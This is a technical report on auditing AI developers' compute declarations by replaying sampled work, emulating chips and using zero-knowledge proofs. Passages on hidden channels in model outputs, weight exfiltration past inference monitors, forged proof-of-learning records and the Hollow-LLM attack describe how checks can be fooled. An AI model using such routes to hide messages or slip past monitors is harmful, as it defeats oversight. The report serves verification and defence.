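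An auditor who replays work on a different chip without emulating the original can still detect large changes. Cankaya tested this by replaying work between the A100 and the H100. When the declared attention program was wrong, the mismatch while reading a prompt was 10.5 times the normal difference between the chips. When the declared weight-compression format was wrong, it was nearly 27 times. A false batch size, or a false number of chips sharing each layer, could not be told apart from the normal difference.

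### What researchers can't yet reproduce

Speed is the most obvious limit. Hawkeye took about 48 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop and desktop processor, to reproduce one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication from an H100 in the common 16-bit format BF16. The H100 takes less than a millisecond. At the Apple chip's speed, passing a 4,000-token text through the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model once would take more than two days, and replaying 1% of the model's training would take about 700,000 years. Badash and colleagues describe their code as a starting point and suggest moving it to GPUs. Even if it ran 10,000 times faster, a hundred machines would need about eight months to replay that 1%.

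Emulation is more realistic for small samples. Cankaya estimates that tens of server processors could check 3,200 requests a day to a model with 100 billion active parameters, assuming that the processors sustain 60% of their peak speed and that emulation makes the work about ten times slower. The same work would need about 15,600 Apple chips at the speed Badash and colleagues measured, so the amount of hardware required is very uncertain. An auditor might do better to replay most of the work on Nvidia chips and use emulation to check a few randomly chosen multiplications.

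None of these projects has reproduced a full training step. Cankaya's emulator doesn't include the backward pass or the communication between chips. In a run like Apertus, 4,096 chips repeatedly add their results together, and the order of addition can affect the sum, so an auditor with a hundred chips would have to add in the same order. The emulator also covers only dense models. Cankaya inspected the code of a mixture-of-experts model and found no new kinds of arithmetic, but hasn't yet emulated one.

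Neither Khattak and Mikaitis's models nor Hawkeye covers the 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's latest chips. An auditor therefore couldn't use these tools to reproduce the training of a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra, which used Nvidia's 4-bit format.

Researchers have modelled the matrix circuits in AMD chips up to the MI300 series but haven't reproduced a whole AI model's computation. That should be easier than it was with Nvidia's cuBLAS, because AMD's matrix library is open source. The MI350X, which an auditor might buy today, belongs to a newer generation that Khattak and colleagues couldn't access.

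The projects described here don't cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainiums or Huawei's Ascends, and nobody seems to have published a comparable model of a TPU or an Ascend. Papers on the Ascend give some details. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that each unit of the chip's matrix circuit can take in 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers at once, but not how it rounds their sum. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) measures how close the Ascend's results come to a 64-bit calculation, but that isn't enough to predict the exact bits the chip will produce.

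Researchers could probably run the same kinds of test on these chips, since the tests involve only choosing inputs and looking at the results. But they would need direct control over the matrix instructions, which a vendor's compiler may not give them, and they would have to investigate each mismatch. AI agents already help write kernels and could probably help investigate mismatches too. Until someone does this work, an auditor who replays a Google training run on Nvidia or AMD hardware will have to accept an approximate match.

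## How does an auditor re-run a sample of the declared work?

An auditor who replays a small part of a developer's work can learn a lot about the rest, provided the developer couldn't predict which part the auditor would choose. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer keeps detailed records of its work and sends the auditor a hash of each one. The hash is a commitment: it doesn't reveal the record, but the developer can no longer alter the record without the hash giving this away.
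2. The auditor picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The developer hands over the matching records, including the inputs, model weights, software versions and claimed results. The auditor hashes them again to check that they are the originals.
4. The auditor runs the same work and compares the results.
5. If the results differ by more than the two sides have agreed to accept, they investigate.

The developer has to commit to its records before the auditor chooses which work to re-run. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for the sample and invent the rest. Cankaya points out that commitments also let an auditor re-examine old records with newer software, so a dishonest developer would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet. The auditor should hide the claimed result from the machine that does the replay, because a compromised machine could return that result as its own.

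### How many samples are enough?

If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. So if all 300 checks are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

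The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. If an auditor checks 300 of those requests, or one in 57 million, the 1% limit still holds.

But 1% of a larger data centre's work is more computing. For the 100,000-chip cluster discussed earlier, a run at the EU threshold is about 3% of 90 days' work, so 100 clean checks would be roughly enough if the auditor had accounted for everything else. A cluster ten times larger would need about 1,000 checks because the same run would be a smaller share of its work.

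These figures hold only if the sample is random. The auditor should also choose records in proportion to the chip-hours they cover, because otherwise a developer could hide one enormous false job among thousands of small honest ones. Sampling can't reveal work that the developer never recorded, so the auditor still needs compute accounting to show that the records cover all the chip-hours.

The formula also assumes that a check never misses a false record. If replays detect only half of the false records they test, 300 clean checks give a limit of about 2% instead of 1%.

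### Replaying part of a training run

For training, the natural record is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers regularly save checkpoints, the training settings and the order of the data so that they could prove they had trained a model themselves.

As Shavit describes the method, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training steps between them. The record passes if:

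distance between the claimed and replayed checkpoints < ε

The tolerance, ε, allows for legitimate differences between chips, but researchers found ways to forge these records using less compute than training takes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then introduced forgeries that needed even less compute and worked across different versions of the check. It concluded that making the method provably robust would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

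Shavit considers compute verification harder than proving ownership of a model. A developer hiding a forbidden training run knows the model's real training history, which a thief doesn't, and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to fake a different history.

Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know the final weights. They would also have to generate each model's random starting weights from a short, known seed, so that they couldn't present one long run as several short ones. Committing to the data in advance is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

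Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related method, proof of training data. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data the model has supposedly just seen. According to Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning. But it works only for supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), and it assumes that models briefly memorise recent data, which may not always be true.

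Random sampling within a single training run can also miss a lot of training hidden by one false record. The developer from the start of this report spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model and declares 0.9 × 10^25. All the undeclared training could fall between two neighbouring checkpoints. If the run has 10,000 such intervals, 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of finding the false one. Proof-of-learning dealt with this by re-running the intervals in which the weights changed most.

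The auditor can do better by sampling all of the developer's work, not just this run. If the developer declared the hidden training's chip-hours as customer queries on the 100,000-chip cluster, about 3.5% of the cluster's declared work would be false, and 100 checks would have a 97% chance of finding some of it.

Training is also harder to replay than inference because each step starts from the result of the previous one and may involve thousands of chips, whereas an auditor can check one customer's request without looking at the others. For a model the size of Apertus, each checkpoint is about 1.1 terabytes. Saving 10,000 of them would require 11 petabytes, and replaying 300 of the intervals between them would take about 270,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the run. With only 100 checkpoints, replaying a single interval would take 90,000 chip-hours.

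A developer whose runs are exactly repeatable could save storage by hashing every checkpoint but keeping only a few. It could then regenerate the others when the auditor asked for them.

### Accepting small differences

If an auditor's chips give slightly different results from the developer's, the auditor can accept the differences, have both sides add numbers in the same order, or have the developer record how it rounded its results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to accept small differences in inference.

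When a language model writes text, it gives every possible next token a score. The serving program typically adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature setting controls how much the random numbers matter. These numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and should usually get the same token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

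If the tokens differ, the auditor measures how far the total for the developer's token falls below the total for the auditor's own choice. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range seen in honest runs. The replay is typically three to five times faster than the original work because the auditor already has the finished text and can feed it to the model all at once, instead of generating it one token at a time.

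With this method, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly when a provider had replaced a model with a 4-bit version. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers. Each "check" in the sampling formula may therefore need to cover a batch of answers rather than one.

The method was less sensitive when honest providers used different hardware. For one 30-billion-parameter model, combining results from A100 and H200 chips widened the range of honest results so much that the standard test missed a small change in temperature. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this.

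Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest serving program out of their main comparison for that model, because its results varied about as much as those from the version with 8-bit working memory. A regulator would also have to decide which differences to treat as normal.

### What a tolerance can hide

A tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an intruder who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. For the same 30-billion-parameter model, their checks limited the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

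That is a large improvement for a company protecting its weights. In a compute audit, though, a developer could use even a slow hidden channel to send instructions to an undeclared job, or to get small results out, over a connection the auditor is watching.

Cankaya warns that unexplained rounding differences could also hide modified software or extra work that the chips process alongside the declared requests. Exact replay makes both much harder to hide, but an auditor who accepts a tolerance needs separate evidence that the chips had no spare capacity.

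### Forcing one order of additions

Even on one type of chip, results can change with the number of requests the chip is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though the program always picked the highest-scoring token.

Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding numbers in the same order however many requests share the chip. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines' version, while DeepSeek reported very little loss for the kernels in its V4 model. But these kernels guarantee matching results only if the auditor uses the same software and type of chip as the developer.

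*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library designed to produce matching results on different chips. RepOps calculates many entries of a matrix in parallel but adds up the products for each entry in a fixed order. It uses 32-bit arithmetic because more chips follow the international standard for that format than for 16-bit numbers.

Arun and colleagues timed RepOps on several Nvidia GPUs and measured its slowdown against ordinary 32-bit software. The slowdown would be greater compared with the faster 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use. They also published a demonstration in which some Llama models gave the same results on an ordinary processor and a GPU. RepOps doesn't yet cover work divided among several chips, so it couldn't replay a run like Apertus.

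Verde also provides a way to settle disputes. Suppose a developer and an auditor run the same training program and get different models:

1. Both send a referee the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. Both re-run the training just before that point, saving checkpoints more often, until they have found the first training step on which they disagree.
3. Both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, calculates it again.

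If each side saves 20 checkpoints per round, the repeated training adds up to less than 6% of the original run:

1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … ≈ 5.3%

The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so a neutral country could settle a dispute between rival states with a modest computer that it trusts. The referee will identify the honest side if there is one, but if both are lying, it can catch one and still accept the other's false result.

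### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add in its own order. Both sides calculate in 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most differences between chips because they are so small.

Rounding alone fails when a result falls close to the boundary between two values. If one chip calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the developer's choice in close cases. This method produced identical models on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

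The log's size is the main obstacle to using the method on large models. For GPT-2, the log took up at least 18 megabytes per training step, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would need more than 500 petabytes, even before allowing for Apertus being a much larger model than GPT-2. The auditor needs hardly any of the log, since replaying a GPT-2 step required only about 20 corrections, but nobody can yet reliably predict which corrections will matter. A developer with exactly repeatable runs might avoid most of the storage by regenerating the log only for the parts the auditor picks.

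A dishonest developer who knew which chip the auditor would use could choose the rounding in close cases to influence the final model. Srivastava and colleagues think this would give the developer little control, because there are few close cases and it would still have to use the declared data and settings.

To find the source of a dispute, both sides build a Merkle tree from their checkpoints. They hash each checkpoint, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. If the final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If not, the two sides follow the mismatches down the tree to the source of the dispute, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints.

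| Approach | Cost to the developer | What a match shows | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (DiFR) | Almost none, but it must share the random seed | The declared model and settings probably produced the text | Inference with up to 30 billion parameters, on Nvidia A100s and H200s |
| Batch-invariant kernels | About 20% of throughput in one report, very little in another | The result is exact, if the auditor uses the same type of chip | A Qwen model (by Thinking Machines) and DeepSeek's V4 |
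| Fixed order across chips (RepOps) | On A100s, 58–98% more time for inference with Llama models and 67–126% for training or fine-tuning them; up to 312% for training DistilBERT, a much smaller model | The result is exact | Up to 8 billion parameters, on one chip at a time |
| Rounding log | 20–40% more training time, plus storage | The result is exact, apart from the developer's choices in close cases | Training with up to 117 million parameters, on three types of Nvidia GPU |

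A regulator could use a tolerance to check work that is already done, if the developer kept the seeds and other records. RepOps and rounding logs change how a developer trains, so a law or treaty would have to require them before the run begins. None of these experiments replayed work on another company's accelerators. RepOps' fixed order of operations should work on AMD's chips, since it relies on standard arithmetic, but somebody would have to write and test the kernels.

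### Is a mismatch a mistake or a lie?

A developer that can't produce a record matching its hash has failed the check. A replay that doesn't reproduce the recorded result is harder to interpret, because the developer may have lied, logged the wrong software version or had a faulty chip. If the auditor's own machines produce different results from each other, the developer may have done nothing wrong.

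Replaying a company's work can reveal honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens, so the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An auditor replaying those answers would have found mismatches.

Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If a developer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, checks won't deter cheating, but an agreement won't last if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn which faults are common. They would also agree on an investigation procedure in which the developer discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear.

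After a mismatch, an auditor could first repeat the replay to rule out a temporary fault in its own hardware. Repeating it on the developer's type of chip would show whether the difference came from the hardware. If the mismatch remained, the two sides could use Verde's method to find the first operation on which they disagree. A bug in a shared library, like the one Yang and colleagues found in cuBLAS, should also show up in other customers' work. The auditor should also ask whether the developer gained anything, since a false record that hides thousands of chip-hours is more suspicious than one that hides none.

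The auditor doesn't have to decide immediately whether a single mismatch was deliberate. One unexplained failure in 300 checks raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of false records from about 1% to 1.6%, which may still be acceptable.

With approximate replay, mismatches are too common to investigate one by one. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatched token, depending on the model. Most honest mismatches occur when two tokens have nearly equal totals, so a mismatch between tokens with very different totals is more suspicious.

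Their monitor combines evidence from many responses. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by:

1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the monitor reacts. The full version averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the software and the mix of requests stay the same as when the auditor measured the mismatch rate for honest responses.

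The monitor raised no false alarms in tests on honest traffic. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm at the first sufficiently unusual token, flagged at least 98% of the honest sequences of 250 responses. The monitor also caught intruders who didn't know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses.

Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. A compute auditor would face the same difficulty, because developers know their own seeds. For one model, the monitor had still not detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token after 250 responses. At that rate, a billion tokens could carry about four megabytes of hidden data, which is far too little to steal a large model quickly but enough for passwords or instructions.

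## Can mathematical proofs replace re-running the work?

An auditor who replays a developer's work needs the model weights and enough hardware to run them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would need neither. The developer runs the model and produces a short mathematical proof that the result is correct, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes powerful hardware, but an ordinary processor from any maker can check it.

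### What a proof shows

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presented the first such system designed for large language models. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, this took 16 minutes and produced an 11-megabyte file. The auditor then sends a prompt, and the developer returns the output with a proof. The proof shows that the developer knows weights matching the commitment, and that running the model with those weights on that prompt gives that output. The auditor sees the prompt, the output and the model's design, but not the weights or any intermediate values.

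The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The auditor can pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and check whether:

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For square matrices with 16,384 rows, calculating *C* takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications, while this check takes about 800 million.

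This test, called Freivalds' algorithm, works only if the auditor has the matrices. zkLLM uses a related method, sumcheck, which works with commitments. Sumcheck checks a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds, so a trillion terms take about 40 rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the developer must give an answer consistent with its previous one. At the end, the auditor needs only a single value derived from each committed matrix.

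Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication. For other functions, the developer proves that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table. A table of every possible input to an exponential would be far too large, so zkLLM splits the exponent into five parts, looks up each one in a table of 65,536 entries and multiplies the results.

### What a proof costs

zkLLM took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of the 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The proof was 188 kilobytes, and checking it took about four seconds. If an auditor sampled 3,000 records of that size, the developer would need about 670 GPU-hours to produce the proofs, and the auditor would need 3.3 hours to check them. A cluster of 100,000 chips gets through 670 chip-hours in 24 seconds, so a developer could easily afford this.

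Proving all of a developer's work would take far too much computation. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested zkLLM's public code on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof took 249 times as long as running the layer normally. They estimate that proving the whole model would take about 25.5 minutes, nearly twice the time originally reported for the larger model, although they used a different version of the A100 and revised code. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about 1,275 GPU-hours.

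The table adds other systems that Xia and colleagues tested or reviewed.

| System | What it proves | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 figures | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| zkLLM, 2026 estimate | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 7 billion parameters | About 1,530 seconds | One A100 |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens a minute | Ordinary server processors |
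| Attestable | Text generation, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | One H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds | One A100 |

Attestable's result is by far the fastest. At 53 tokens a second, 3,000 proofs of 2,048 tokens each would take about 32 GPU-hours. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that by 12 August 2026 Attestable had neither said which proof system it used nor released anything outsiders could run. An auditor can't rely on a proof without knowing why a false one would fail, so publishing the method matters more here than speed.

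Proofs are slow partly because the matrix circuits in AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. zkLLM's proofs use numbers of about 256 bits, which leaves those circuits idle. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, that adds up to about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so the software has to work through the model one layer at a time.

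### Proving a training run

Training is much harder to prove because each step adds a backward pass and an update to the weights. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for networks far smaller than today's language models. A later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. VeriLoRA can handle much larger models, but only for LoRA fine-tuning. In Xia and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took about 11,000 times as long as running it.

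zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving something about the finished model, such as how well it performs on inputs that the auditor chooses. The cost doesn't depend on how long the training took. For the same reason, the proof can't help with a compute declaration, since a developer that used ten times the declared compute could still produce a valid one.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to prove facts about the training itself. They estimate that it would add about 2–10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. It would work like this:

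1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A separate device, ideally one the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between servers.
3. Once the developer can no longer change these records, the auditor picks training steps, and individual numbers within them, at random.
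4. The developer re-runs the chosen steps on its own chips and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed inputs.

This scheme therefore still requires replay, but moves it to the developer's own machines. The auditor checks a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which takes milliseconds on a laptop.

The scheme could also check a declared compute total cheaply. The committed procedure fixes the FLOP per step, so a developer hiding compute would have to train a larger model, use more data or run more steps. A wider model would produce weight records of the wrong shape, undeclared data would not match the data commitment, and the network device would count the extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000–25,000 for a $100 million run. A broader audit of whether the developer followed the declared procedure would cost about $326,000.

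### How it handles real arithmetic

Freivalds' algorithm can reject an honest result when the numbers are in BF16, because *A* × (*B* × *r*) and *C* × *r* add them in different orders. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead split each BF16 number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, all of which are whole numbers that a proof system can handle. The proof then checks that the chip followed the rules for multiplying, adding and rounding the numbers.

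They estimate that each multiplication and addition would take about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up a proof. One large matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B would then need about 5 × 10^13 constraints, which would take roughly 14 hours to prove on 1,024 GPUs. The auditor would therefore check only 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each result. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10^−20. With sampling, proving an entire training step would take about seven hours on the same GPUs and cost $14,000.

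However, the circuit that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe rounds differently from an H100. It adds one product at a time and rounds each total to the nearest value. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an H100 adds 16 products at once and cuts off the extra digits. The circuit would therefore often reject honest work. The proposal lists as an open problem that every type of chip needs its own version of the circuit. No one has yet written the H100 version, so the figure of 90 constraints is a guess based on a different calculation from the one an H100 performs.

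### What works so far

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of making training exactly repeatable, which the scheme requires. On eight H100s training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 1.6% to 8.2%, and higher for longer texts. They also timed the hashing, which adds 1.6–3.3% with their current program. They expect a better program to add 0.5–1.5%. The proving speeds and the overhead for a 405-billion-parameter model are estimates.

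The largest training runs usually split individual layers among the chips in a server, but the repeatability test didn't. Splitting layers requires the chips to exchange data, and making those exchanges repeatable with Nvidia's current communication software cut their bandwidth by at least 64%, which could add another 6–10% to training time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the chips could avoid much of this delay by calculating while they wait, but they haven't tested this on a full run, so the total increase in training time could exceed 10%.

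Of the thirteen open problems they list, they consider three critical:

- Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in real floating-point arithmetic, even for a transformer with a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest step and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.
- The backward pass of attention takes 23–82% longer when it has to be exactly repeatable. They want to get this below 5%.
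- The auditor has to match the bytes on the network to the numbers in the training records. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, can arrange the same data differently depending on its settings, and Nvidia doesn't guarantee a fixed format.

The last two look like hard but ordinary engineering. The whole claim depends on the proof of the backward pass, and demonstrating that proof on a small model would support the 36-month estimate much better than any refinement of the cost tables.

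Even a working version would cover only the pre-training of dense models. Mixture-of-experts architectures, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres are among the open problems, and many of the newest models use at least one of these. Hardware faults would also cause trouble, as they do in a replay. A run of this size would probably have hundreds of silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning.

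### What a valid proof leaves out

Most proof systems first convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. This hardly affects quality. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the developer's chips carried out, so the proven output may not match the logged answer.

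A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the sum is the same in any order, and chips from different makers would get the same results for the matrix multiplications. Attestable already does these multiplications in whole numbers. Training in 8-bit whole numbers would also make Freivalds' algorithm usable, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely that way.

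Mathematical proofs often don't keep everything secret. zkLLM assumes that the model's design is public, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. This incomplete secrecy matters mainly between rival states. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design keeps the training procedure private and publishes only its hash.

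A more serious gap for a compute audit is that proving an answer correct doesn't prove how much work went into it. Xia and colleagues describe an attack, Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a large model but chooses weights that let a much smaller calculation produce the same answers. A developer could log the chip-hours the large model would need, run the small calculation instead, and use the spare chips for secret training, and every proof would still be valid. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights from the auditor, who might otherwise notice something odd about them. As with replay, the auditor would also need compute accounting to find runs the developer left out.

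### Does proving depend on Nvidia?

At present, almost every proving system that can handle a large language model runs on GPUs. zkLLM and zkDL use proving software written in CUDA. DeepProve can run on ordinary processors, but its published results are for models with at most 270 million parameters.

Other hardware could do some of the computation needed to generate proofs. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerator designs for zero-knowledge proofs, including custom and reprogrammable chips. One project, MORPH, ran two of the main operations on Google's TPU v6e. It was up to ten times as fast as an earlier GPU system on one operation and about as fast on the other. Only three of the twenty projects reported tests on AI models or circuits, all of them image networks, so it is unclear how well the designs would work for a large language model.

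This dependence matters much less than it does in a replay. If an auditor replays work on a compromised chip, the chip could return a false match. A compromised chip that produces a proof can leak the developer's secrets or fail to finish, but it can't make a false statement pass a sound check. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to confidential computing, which depends on trusting the chip's maker. An auditor who distrusts Intel could recheck the proof on an AMD or Arm processor in a few seconds.

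The auditor has to trust the checking software. When Xia and colleagues changed only the weights in their revised version of zkLLM's public code, the proof still passed, because the code didn't tie the weight values to the claim. Both sides would need to examine the checker closely before using it, though it is much smaller than Nvidia's drivers and libraries.

The frontier training proposal depends on Nvidia in more ways than zkLLM does. It needs fixed settings for Nvidia's cuBLAS and NCCL, and one of its three ways to match network traffic to training records requires Nvidia to add a special mode to NCCL. Traffic that stays inside a server on NVLink doesn't reach the network device. In the version that needs no new equipment, a network card such as Nvidia's BlueField would do the hashing and sign the results, so the auditor would again rely on a supplier's keys.

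Cankaya prefers replaying samples in rooms with no outside connection and treats proofs as a tentative backup. Both methods sample randomly from the same kind of committed records, so a developer could start keeping those records for replay, and an auditor could switch to proofs later if they came to require little enough compute.

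## What would an independent verification system be built from?

The replay system that Cankaya prefers to mathematical proofs is described in a 2026 working draft, published to attract criticism, and nobody has built all of it. It addresses the hardest case, in which rival states check each other and neither accepts chips the other made. Each side relies on its own machines, and the only parts both sides must accept are simple enough to inspect, such as glass fibres.

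### One request, from arrival to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. The request enters a monitored group of servers over a fibre link, and the answer leaves over the same link. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, makes the record:

1. The tap receives everything that crosses the link, including other customers' traffic and routine file transfers. It hashes the stream in groups of packets, without working out which packets belong to which request.
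2. The hashes travel to the verifier over a fibre that splits in two, so that both sides get the same copy. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden messages. Each side notes when the hashes arrive.
3. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.

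Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick the hashes that cover this request:

1. The verifier sends its choice into a sealed room in the prover's data centre, over a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The prover supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entry and the details needed for a replay, such as the batch size.
3. Three separate machines each check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the request and its answer, and replay the work.
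4. Each machine then screens the work against the agreed rules, such as whether the model was on a list of approved ones.
5. The machines compare verdicts. If they agree, the room releases a minimal result to both sides. When nothing is wrong, this can be just the hashes that the verifier asked about.

If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

Cankaya calls for at least three machines with different hardware, software and supply chains. One belongs to the prover, one to the verifier and one to a third party. The verdict must be unanimous, so the verifier's machine protects the verifier from a false all-clear, and the prover's machine protects the prover from leaks and false accusations. The third machine helps show who is at fault when the other two disagree, and an attacker would have to defeat it as well. But any party can block a verdict, including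 a guilty prover. Cankaya regards the investigation that would follow as partly a political question and leaves it open.

### A small device in charge of a fast one

A machine fast enough to replay AI work is too complicated for anyone to secure fully, even against their own suppliers. Cankaya therefore divides each party's machine into a small device that the party trusts, called the instructor, and an ordinary accelerator that it doesn't have to trust, called the executor.

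The instructor holds the prover's claimed result but sends the executor only the inputs, then compares the executor's result with the claimed one. A compromised accelerator could make an honest record fail by returning a wrong result, but it couldn't copy the claimed answer to make a false record pass. A verifier could therefore use Nvidia chips for the heavy computation without relying on Nvidia's assurances.

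The protection is incomplete because the prover supplies the inputs and could hide the expected answer in them, where a chip it had tampered with could read it. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya concedes that using the prover's technology to catch the prover's lies seems fallible. Cankaya's set-up adds a replay device that the verifier controls, as an approximate second check. The verifier could also emulate a few randomly chosen multiplications on an ordinary processor.

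Researchers have built devices that resemble the instructor. TrustGuard, one of the precedents Cankaya cites, puts a small gatekeeper between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The gatekeeper repeats the processor's arithmetic and checks its use of memory before letting any output leave. The prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Another project, SAFER PATH, used a small trusted device to direct a bank of untrusted processors. Its prototype had 30 identical cores on a single FPGA, so it didn't test whether using different kinds of hardware helps.

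FPGAs suit this job partly because the manufacturer doesn't have to know what circuit the chip will hold. The German company Infodas sells an FPGA-based network card for classified networks and configures it in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory.

### Taps that both sides can check

The verifier relies on the tap, but the tap sits in the prover's building and handles the prover's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that neither side has to take on trust.

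Each packet has a header containing addresses and other technical details, including some arbitrary numbers. The prover could use these numbers to send hidden messages, so the gateway overwrites them. It can't set them all to zero, because some must be unpredictable to protect the connection from hijackers. Instead, each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If either side chose honestly, the other can't control the result.

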